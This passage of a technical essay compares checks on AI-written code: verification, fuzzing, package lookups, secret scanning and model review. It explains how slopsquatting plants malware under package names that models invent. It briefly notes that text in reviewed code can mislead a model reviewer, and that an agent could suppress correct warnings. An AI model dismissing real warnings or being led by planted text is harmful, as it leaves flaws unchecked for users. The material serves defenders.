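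If a specification is too strict, somebody may notice, because nobody can prove that a program meets it. Ye and colleagues let an agent submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and found several errors this way that their own reviewers had missed. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to the error.

If models can now prove nearly any small program correct, they are limited by how well they can write the specification. The strongest model in *VeriContest* wrote an acceptable specification for 57.16% of the problems, but produced the specification, code and proof together for only 6.76%. Even with perfect proofs, it could have produced all three for no more than about 57%. Those problems also come with exact descriptions, whereas the developer's request for the invoice service never mentioned who may read an invoice.

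### Fuzzing a verified program

Agents have also written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of it. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the language, describes this as having "proved the code correct" and shows a theorem in support, which states that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original data.

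This guarantee is useful but limited on its own. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only data that the matching compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a file that the compressor would never produce.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this program. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and left a Claude agent to attack it. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, built versions of the program with sanitizers and wrote 48 attack files modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times.

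They found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two other bugs. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads a huge amount of data into a tiny space, causing a buffer overflow.

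The experiment covers only one program, and an unusually clean one, so it does not show what share of flaws an agent would find by fuzzing ordinary generated code. Still, it shows that fuzzing is worthwhile even after verification, because a fuzzer runs the whole program, including the parts outside the proof.

The software that checks proofs can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a buffer overflow that made Lean appear to accept a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem, whose real proof is enormous. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Ye and colleagues used version 4.29.1, but this does not mean that any of their agents' proofs relied on the bug. One precaution is to check important proofs with several independently written kernels, and Lean's presentation lists at least three. This would not have prevented the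 overflow, which was in the code that runs Lean programs rather than in the kernel.

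## Checks on packages and secrets

Tests and proofs would do little to catch the invoice service's other two flaws, the made-up package `pdfinvoicekit` and the hard-coded `STORAGE_KEY`. Assessing either flaw requires information from outside the project, such as who published the package and whether the key still works.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

Models write package names by predicting likely text, so they can name packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests two sources of error. Tutorials often call a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and models learn that name instead. Models also overextend naming conventions. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember ships modules with names like `@ember/service` only inside its main package, but all five models in the study treated some of them as separate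 packages.

PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript, don't review first-time uploads, and registering a name is free. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of coding questions, collect the package names that don't exist and publish malware under them. The search is cheap, since Churilov's 199,840 test answers cost about $1,160 in model fees. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may suggest one of those names, and the installer fetches the attacker's package. The attack has been called slopsquatting since April 2025. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word came out of a conversation about registry logs, which record failed requests and so show which missing names people try to install.

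The attack is worthwhile only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* with 16 models and 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% were not in the registries, including 205,474 distinct names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models.

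The researchers then repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore repeat a question a few times and register only the names that recur.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same set of prompts to five newer models, which invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8%. Commercial models seem to have improved little, but the comparison is inexact because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, and did not ask the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. None of the five worked as an agent that could look names up. Small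 models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of Python package names, or 11.5% when the system retrieved relevant information for them.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers seem slow to register invented names, however. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public throughout, and those names were registered no more often than the rest, although the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

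### Looking up the package

The simplest check is whether the package exists in the registry. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that checks this before an agent can save its list of packages or run an install command that names a version. The check comes first because installing a package can run its code immediately. If the name is missing from the registry, YUL blocks the change and prompts the agent to use a real package. It would have caught `pdfinvoicekit` on the day the model made it up.

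An existence check passes once an attacker has registered the package name, so it rejects names that would have failed to install anyway and accepts the dangerous ones. It is still worth having, because an unregistered name could otherwise stay in the project's package list until somebody registers it. Spracklen and colleagues prefer a list of packages known to be good, but they call this a blunt method that needs constant updating.

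A check can also use a package's age and reputation. If `pdfinvoicekit` appeared last week, has few downloads and links to no public source code, it is suspicious. But an attacker can register a name early and wait, or inflate the download count with a script, and a legitimate new package can look just as suspicious. These signs are therefore better used to refer a package to a person than to accept or reject it automatically.

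Another check looks up each package and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) used such a database to examine pull requests, which are changes submitted for review. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so this doesn't prove that agents choose worse. For 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a fixed version already existed, so a lookup could have pointed to it. Fixing the vulnerability required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 13% of people's.

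It is unclear how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new package, but Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 additions in 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection. Either a few pull requests add many packages, or the two studies count additions differently.

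A vulnerability database contains only reported problems, so it would have no entry for a malicious package named `pdfinvoicekit` published yesterday. Some databases also record known malware, which helps when a package name has been used for malware before. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once been used for malware that the registries later removed.

### Scanning for malware

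A malware scanner reads the package itself and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as code that collects passwords during installation and sends them to an unknown server. It doesn't rely on earlier reports, so it can catch new attacks. SocketAI uses language models to review npm packages. Its developers tested it on 5,115 packages, of which 2,180 were malicious. With GPT-4, now an old model, its precision was 99%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97%, so its recall must have been about 95%.

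The precision would be much lower on a real registry. In the test, 43% of the packages were malicious, and the published figures imply that the scanner wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless ones. Suppose 100 packages in 100,000 are malicious. The scanner would catch about 95 of them but also raise about 700 false alarms, so only about one report in eight would be right. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded, but false alarms would clearly outnumber real finds.

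### When a safe package turns malicious

Suppose the attacker first publishes a harmless `pdfinvoicekit` 1.0 that produces good PDFs. It passes every scan and gains users for a year. Then version 1.1 arrives with code that steals passwords. The project's package list might contain either of these lines:

```text
pdfinvoicekit>=1.0
pdfinvoicekit==1.0
```

With `>=`, the next fresh installation can fetch version 1.1 even though nobody at the company has changed anything, so reviewers have no diff to check. The clean result for version 1.0 was correct, but it doesn't cover version 1.1. `==` pins the version, so the installer keeps fetching 1.0. A lock file records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in. It often also records a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that the installer can reject an altered one.

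Pinning a package also blocks security fixes, and agents often pin old versions that they remember from training. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks, three times each. Among the runs in which the agent declared the relevant package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose something other than the latest release in 29%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Much of this came from GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, where both agents chose outdated versions every time. Without those tasks, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. When YUL rejected an old version and named the newest, the agents ended up using the newest in 93% and 96% of cases.

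An old version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and outsiders have had the least time to examine the newest one. Some teams therefore impose a cooldown, which delays every update by several days in the hope that someone else will find any malware first. Sharma and colleagues object that this leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer. YUL also accepts `>=1.0` because that line allows the latest release, but it would allow a malicious release too. A sensible compromise is to pin versions and delay ordinary updates, but install fixes for known vulnerabilities immediately.

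Attackers do use trusted packages in this way. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, they compromised npm packages so that the packages searched the machine for passwords and keys when installed. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of those secrets still worked when the company analysed them. The compromised packages would have passed an existence check. A malicious `pdfinvoicekit` could steal the invoice service's storage key in the same way, even if the key were in a separate file on the machine rather than in the code.

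### Finding a secret in the code

A secret scanner can recognise a key by its pattern. Many providers give their keys a fixed beginning and length. If the storage provider's keys always consist of `EXAMPLE-` and eight characters from 0–9 and a–f, this rule finds them:

```text
EXAMPLE-[0-9a-f]{8}
```

Such a rule rarely raises false alarms, but it misses passwords that people choose themselves and keys from providers that no rule covers.

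Scanners can also look for randomness, since computers generate most keys at random. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the text's characters that are the character c. Text scores higher when it uses many different characters about equally often. A random key of 40 letters and digits usually scores above 4.5 bits per character, while ordinary English of that length usually stays below 4. On short texts the measure hardly works. The random part of the invoice service's key, `9f2c41d7`, has eight different characters and scores exactly 3 bits, but so does the word `customer`. Scanners therefore also consider the context, and here the variable name `STORAGE_KEY` is a much better clue than the entropy.

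The most direct way for a scanner to test a key is to use it to send the provider a harmless request. If the provider accepts the request, the key works. A rejection is less conclusive, because the scanner may have contacted the wrong system. Many keys can't be tested at all, since each provider needs its own test and some systems are reachable only from inside the company. GitGuardian calculates that a company acting only on confirmed keys would ignore 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian's own risk score rates as critical.

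All these methods need text to scan, and an agent can expose a key without storing it in the code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes keys written into plain-language instructions, or printed by a program, which puts them in the text the model reads. Existing detectors do not cover either case. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that such output may never be saved in a form a scanner could examine later.

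### Why deleting the key is not enough

If a scanner catches `STORAGE_KEY` before the commit leaves the developer's machine, the agent can remove the line and rewrite the commit. After the commit reaches a shared server, other people may have copied it, and rewriting the project's history doesn't change their copies. Churilov accidentally published his list of invented names, then removed it from the project's current files in August 2026 and from its whole history in November, but a copy that somebody else made in July still contains it.

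Unlike a list of names, a key can be cancelled, which makes every copy useless. The company should issue a new key through a secrets manager, switch the service over, cancel the old key and search the provider's log for uses it doesn't recognise. If outsiders could read the repository, the company should cancel the old key first, even though the service won't be able to save PDFs for a while.

More than 64% of the leaked keys that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Owners may leave leaked keys in place because replacing one can break every program that uses it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats GitGuardian's numbers as a vendor's claims, but cites academic work by Meli and colleagues that also found many keys still valid long after they were committed.

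### Secrets in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company sells secret detection, so it benefits commercially if the problem grows. It also reported that the number of public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

It also reports that 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 3.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the monthly figures, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, because a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as the rate for people.

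GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Commit size may explain part of it. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so the number of secrets per line may have been fairly normal. GitGuardian says in one place that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code's commits remained larger, so it is unclear whether commit size contributed to the fall. People who rely on Claude Code may also differ from other programmers in experience or in the kind of software they build. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers still control what they commit.

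The December figures give no reason to scan an agent's commits more or less strictly than a person's. At 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, a team that makes 1,000 commits a month would have to replace about 13 secrets every month if nothing blocked them first.

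## Review by language models and by people

Scanners, tests and proofs check for problems that somebody has described in advance. A reviewer starts from the change and asks what could go wrong, so a colleague might notice the missing ownership check in the invoice service. Language models now do much of this reviewing, and they can notice such a flaw too, though not reliably.

### How a model reviews a change

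Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who work at Airbnb, describe a language model reviewer in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. It follows the same instructions that Airbnb uses for its own pull requests. The model receives the diff and three tools, for reading a file, listing a directory and searching file names. It has up to 60 turns to explore the project. It then lists its findings, each with the relevant lines, an explanation and a fix, and leaves out any with a confidence below 0.7.

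In a good review of the invoice service's download function, the model would find that the query selects an invoice using only the number in the address. It would then read the rest of the file and find that the search function filters by customer, which suggests that one customer can download another's invoice. To confirm this, it would look for an ownership check elsewhere, such as in code that runs before every request. If it could run the program, it would also log in as one customer and request another's invoice. If the PDF came back, it would report the flaw with the request as evidence, or draft a patch.

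The model used the search function and the many similar programs in its training data to infer, without being given a rule, that invoices are private. It can therefore raise a policy flaw that no scanner has a rule for, although its inference is still a guess.

Some reviewers, such as the one at Airbnb, which could only read files, skip the confirmation. Others put most of their effort into it. Theori's tool produced 8,827 raw detections in the 28 applications described earlier, and Help Net Security reports that only 434 were left after the company removed duplicates and built exploits for the rest. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) instead starts with reports from the scanners Semgrep and Bandit. One agent chooses specialist agents to investigate the code behind each report, and the confirmed findings become a request for fixes, which a person can read before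 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, acts on it. This should remove many of the scanners' false alarms, but a reviewer that looked only at scanner reports would not find the missing ownership check.

The same model can also reach different verdicts on the same code. It chooses each word partly at random, so one run may open a file that another run never opens. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep, the company behind the static tool, reports that three identical searches of one application for missing ownership checks produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which overlapped only partly. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details in large projects, where they have to replace some of what they have read with a summary. Inconsistent results cause trouble for software that tracks flaws, because it often assumes that a flaw missing from the latest scan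 has been fixed.

### Semgrep's tests on web applications

Those repeated searches were a side experiment. In the main test, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) and Codex (running o4-mini) each searched 11 Python web applications for six kinds of flaw. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 reports by hand. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, which made up 14% of its reports, and Codex found 21, which made up 18% of its reports.

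Claude Code did better on missing ownership checks, where 13 of its 59 reports were right, than on SQL injection, where only 2 of 38 were. But ten of the 13 correct reports came from a single application in which every report was right. In the other applications, only 3 of 49 were. According to Semgrep, many of the false reports looked convincing until somebody tested them. Static tools do better on SQL injection than on missing ownership checks.

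The prompt probably led to more false alarms. Whether or not an application had any vulnerabilities of the given kind, the agent was told that somebody had reported several and was asked to find them all. Semgrep also sells a competing kind of tool, and both models are now well out of date.

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) tests newer models, this time on open-source projects whose real flaws Semgrep researchers had already listed. The list made it possible to measure recall.

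| Reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a tuned prompt | 68.8 | 9.2 | $0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a tuned prompt | 71.4 | 12.6 | $0.77 |
| Claude Security (Anthropic's product, with Opus 4.8) | 63.6 | 12.2 | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Semgrep's product, with Opus 4.8) | 69.4 | 43.5 | $0.62 |

Precision was far higher than in 2025, although the prompts had also improved. Recall was poor because the models never looked at most of the code, and on their own they missed up to 90% of the endpoints. Semgrep's product uses static analysis to list every endpoint, then gives them to the model one at a time.

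This explanation is plausible, since three of the four reviewers run the same model. The size of the advantage is less certain. Semgrep compiled the list of real flaws itself, and if it used its own tools to do so, the list would favour its product. The company also says that its product's lead fell from seven- or eightfold to 3.5-fold when its staff improved the prompt for the plain models, and a still better prompt might reduce it further. Semgrep's product performed best but still missed more than half of the flaws.

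### Old flaws and fresh changes

When a model searches a mature application for vulnerabilities, much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. A diff removes that difficulty, but the reviewer must still work out how a few new lines affect code that the diff may not show.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested both tasks on real vulnerabilities that Airbnb had recorded and since fixed. For 40 of them, the model reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw, and for 49 it searched the project as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the model's findings would have largely removed the known flaw.

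| Model | Found in the original pull request (%) | Found in the existing code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 36.7 |

All three models did better on existing code than on pull requests, but old flaws are not necessarily easier to find, because the instructions also differed. For pull requests, the model was told to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. For existing code, it was told to do a full audit and given examples of flaws common at Airbnb. The search of existing code also started from a list of files, apparently those that the later fix changed. That would mostly solve the problem of where to look, and it may be why recall here is so much higher than the 9% to 13% that Semgrep measured for models working alone.

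Some failures on pull requests came from not investigating. In 12 of the 40, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. These were mostly small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change. Authorization flaws often enter through such changes. Other failures came from weak reasoning. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both found code that bypassed authorization. Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unusual way of writing the program, while GPT-5.5 identified that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

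Each result comes from a single run on a few dozen flaws, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged its own work.

All three models consistently missed errors in business logic, resource exhaustion, and responses that revealed fields meant for internal use. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri point out that nobody can infer from the structure of the code which fields are internal. A model reviewer can therefore find a policy flaw when the code contains a hint of the rule, as in the invoice service, but has little chance otherwise. Models can also miss local flaws. Three times, GPT-5.5 read a file that used an unsafe default YAML loader, the same kind of mistake that Kimi-K3 made in its archive importer, and reported nothing, although a simple pattern rule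 would catch that call every time.

### A larger test on fresh changes

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 changes that introduced a vulnerability into Firefox, OpenSSL or one of seven other projects written in C, C++ or Rust. Each model received the diff, the commit message and the rest of the project, but no later history or internet access. A model got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. The researchers also repaired every change and had the models review the repaired versions.

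| Model | All flaws found (%) | Memory-safety flaws found (%) | Logic errors found (%) | Repaired changes with at least one finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1 | 84.0 | 69.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2 | 82.4 | 67.4 | 82.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 61.6 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 69.6 | 43.0 | 59.6 |
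| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 75.8 |

The top four models are statistically tied. Progress between releases can be quick. For example, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found. Every model did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety errors. A logic error isn't always a policy flaw, but the reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do to recognise either one.

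In about 68% of the misses, the model reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different cause. A benchmark that checked only the location would have counted these as successes. A developer who trusted such a report might repair the wrong thing and merge the real flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) measures the same problem on 12 malicious pull requests. CodeRabbit's commercial reviewer blocked ten of them but identified the vulnerability in only four. The researchers' own system, PRGuard, also blocked ten and gave the correct reason each time.

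A team that refused to merge any change with a finding would have stopped 97% of the repaired changes if it had used GLM 5.3, and 60% if it had used GPT-5.6 Sol (last column of the table). Some of these findings may be correct, because a repaired change can have other flaws. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, so it is unknown how many of the stopped merges would have been justified.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) finds that the best automated reviewers catch only about a third of defects of all kinds, and concludes that they should assist people rather than decide what to merge. Two of the three reviewing systems in that test could not use tools or run code, so an agent that can do both might do better. In the same test, Google's Gemini Code Assist detected only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments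 sound would not notice that it misses so many defects.

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* calls the company's own review tool, Taskflow Agent, "very effective" at finding authorization bypasses and missing ownership checks. Independent tests of developers' review tools give mixed results. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex Security, OpenAI's security reviewer, the model's recall fell from 55.8% to 47.5%, mainly because it more often reported nothing. The average review cost about five times as much. They used the product only to scan diffs and turned off its ability to delegate work to other agents, so the test did not cover everything it can do. The product might also have raised fewer false alarms, which the benchmark cannot measure.

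Defending Code, a review program that Anthropic publishes as an example for others, raised the share of real flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 found from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished reviewing. It also filed 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5, which gives the developer over three times as many reports to read, and it cost about ten times the typical amount.

### When a model reviews its own code

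*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, but raises the objection that if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the mistakes that family tends to make.

Models can recognise many of the flaws in their own code when asked, as Sun and colleagues' experiment showed. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 programs that a solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models identified 70 of them (78.7%). CodeQL found none of the flaws in the study's full set of 90. But here too the models reviewed only vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often they would flag safe code.

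Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, a statistically significant difference.

That seems to support the objection, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. On code alone, the original model scored higher than the outside reviewers. The experiment was small and covered errors of all kinds, and Song could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

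The larger benchmark suggests that different models share many blind spots. All eight models in the test by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would be 265 times the product of their eight miss rates,

265 × 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.05,

so even one such flaw would have been surprising. Shared training data could cause this, but so could flaws that are hard for any reviewer, or a judge that was too strict about them. Adding models also helps less and less. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 flaws, and the other five models added only four.

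The objection is therefore partly right, but it applies to more than models reviewing their own work. A reviewer model from another developer is worth having if it is strong and the team can afford it, but a weak one adds little. Untrusted text, such as comments in the code or the description of a change, can also mislead any model that reads it.

### How much people still review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company of several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

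The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved about twice as many without comment afterward. The steady number of commented reviews suggests that people had little extra attention to give, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 changed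 lines compared with 41 for others.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence about security, because developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and a customer who can read other people's invoices may never report it. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so the numbers will differ elsewhere.

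Overconfidence can make the shortage of attention worse. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but trusted it more. The experiment predates agents that write whole changes, and assistants have improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect is of little use today. But a person who believes the code is secure has little reason to look for a flaw, and a confident explanation from an agent could well discourage a reviewer from looking too.

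### Judgements that need a person

Andrew Wesie of Theori told Help Net Security that teams have "no option" but to use automated tools for line-by-line review. His company sells such tools, but the figures from He and colleagues are consistent with his view. Wesie would keep people in charge of the overall design, product decisions and threat models, which describe who might attack a system and what they could gain.

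In the invoice service, somebody has to decide whether accounts clerks may read every invoice or only those of the customers they deal with. They also have to know whether a customer's accountant counts as the customer, which fields on an invoice are internal, and how many downloads per minute are normal. A model's review can include these questions, and a good model might flag places where the code is inconsistent about them. But it can't determine the right answers from the code, because the code may be wrong.

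The person who answers needs to know the business more than the programming language, so they may not be the colleague who normally approves the diff. It makes sense to ask before the agent starts work and to record the answers where agents and reviewers will read them. Developers can then turn some answers into tests, such as the one where Alice requests Bob's invoice, so nobody has to remember those rules at every review.

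New exceptions to a rule still need a person's approval. A change that lets a support team open any invoice may be one line long and pass every check designed only to find mistakes. A person should read such changes carefully even if a model reviews the rest. Teams should select them by what they affect, such as permissions or personal data, rather than by the length of the diff.

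## What the checks catch together

The invoice service has five problems: the four flaws in its code and the command that emptied the invoices table. The table below shows whether each output check described so far would catch them. "Caught" means the check would normally report the problem without special preparation. "If written" means someone first has to write a rule, test or specification for it. "Possibly" applies to reviewers, who need no rule but don't notice the same things every time.

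| Check | SQL injection | Missing ownership check | Made-up package | Hard-coded key | `DELETE` command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Caught | If written | If written | If written | Missed |
| Data-flow analysis | Caught | If written | Missed | If written | Missed |
| Security tests | If written | If written | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fuzzing | If written | If written | Missed | Missed | Missed |
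| Formal verification | If written | If written | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Package lookup | Missed | Missed | Caught, until somebody registers the name | Missed | Missed |
| Secret scanning | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Review by a model or a person | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Missed |

Every check misses the command because the command left nothing in the diff. No entry for the missing ownership check is "Caught". Five methods could find it, but all five will miss it if nobody has stated the rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

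### How recall adds up

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, and 200 of them contain one flaw each, 150 local flaws and 50 policy flaws. Check A finds 90% of the local flaws, check B finds 80%, and neither finds any policy flaws. A's overall recall is 135/200, or 67.5%, and B's is 120/200, or 60%. If we treat these two figures as independent, the number of flaws that get past both checks should be

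200 × 0.325 × 0.40 = 26.

But this calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the checks make independent errors on the local flaws only, the number is

150 × 0.10 × 0.20 + 50 = 53,

or about twice as many. A leaves 65 flaws, of which 15 are local and 50 are policy flaws. B finds 12 of those 65, so its recall on what A leaves is about 18%, not 60%.

A third check like B would find only two or three more flaws. A reviewer who found 30% of the policy flaws and nothing else would find 15 more, despite an overall recall of 7.5%. A new check's recall on the flaws that the existing checks miss therefore matters more than its overall recall.

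Even 53 may be too low, because checks often miss the same local flaws. Semgrep and CodeQL largely missed the same vulnerable programs in the comparison described earlier. If B missed every local flaw that A missed, 65 flaws would remain.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose A also raises a false alarm on 5% of the changes that have no flaw. The table shows what happens if the share of flawed changes falls but the mix of local and policy flaws stays the same.

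| | 200 of 1,000 changes flawed | 20 of 1,000 changes flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that A finds | 135 | 13.5 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 77% | 22% |

The check is the same in both columns, with a recall of 67.5%. Its precision falls because there are fewer flaws to find and slightly more flaw-free changes that can trigger false alarms. A precision figure measured on deliberately risky code, such as CodeShield's 96%, is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary work. Precision will also fall if a team gets its agents to write safer code.

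Each added check adds false alarms. If 20 changes are flawed and B also flags 5% of the sound changes, independently of A, the two checks together find about 15 flaws and raise about 96 false alarms, a precision of 13%.

### Block, warn or repair

When a check reports a flaw, the team can block the change, warn the developer or return the report to the agent for repair. Blocking suits checks with high precision. If the team blocked every change that A flagged, and only 20 changes were flawed, nearly four out of five blocks would stop a sound change. A mistaken warning does less harm, but somebody has to read it, and people learn to ignore a check that is usually wrong. An agent will keep reading the reports, but it may damage working code in response to a false report.

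The team could block only the changes that both checks flag. In the example with 20 flawed changes, A and B would both flag about 11 flaws and two or three false alarms, a precision of just over 80%. The agent could deal with the remaining reports. With real tools, precision would improve less if the tools shared some of their false alarms.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that combines all three responses. A new version of a program has to pass its tests, add no serious flaws that static analysis can detect, and stay within a limit on changed lines. It also has to keep the protections that the system listed beforehand, such as a function that validates input. If a critical protection has disappeared, the gate rejects the version. If a less important one has disappeared, the gate either sends the version back to the agent for another attempt or just issues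 a warning. When the agent runs out of attempts, the system restores the last accepted version. With the full system, agents completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when nothing could reject their work.

An agent can also dismiss a finding. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is real, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In Java code, the comment `//NOSONAR` silences every warning from the static analysis tool SonarQube on that line. A broader form of suppression can silence a rule for a whole class, including code added later, so the agent's instructions favour the comment. Without suppression, false alarms would come back with every scan. But an agent can also easily use it to dismiss a correct warning, so a person should review new suppressions.

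### Repair loops

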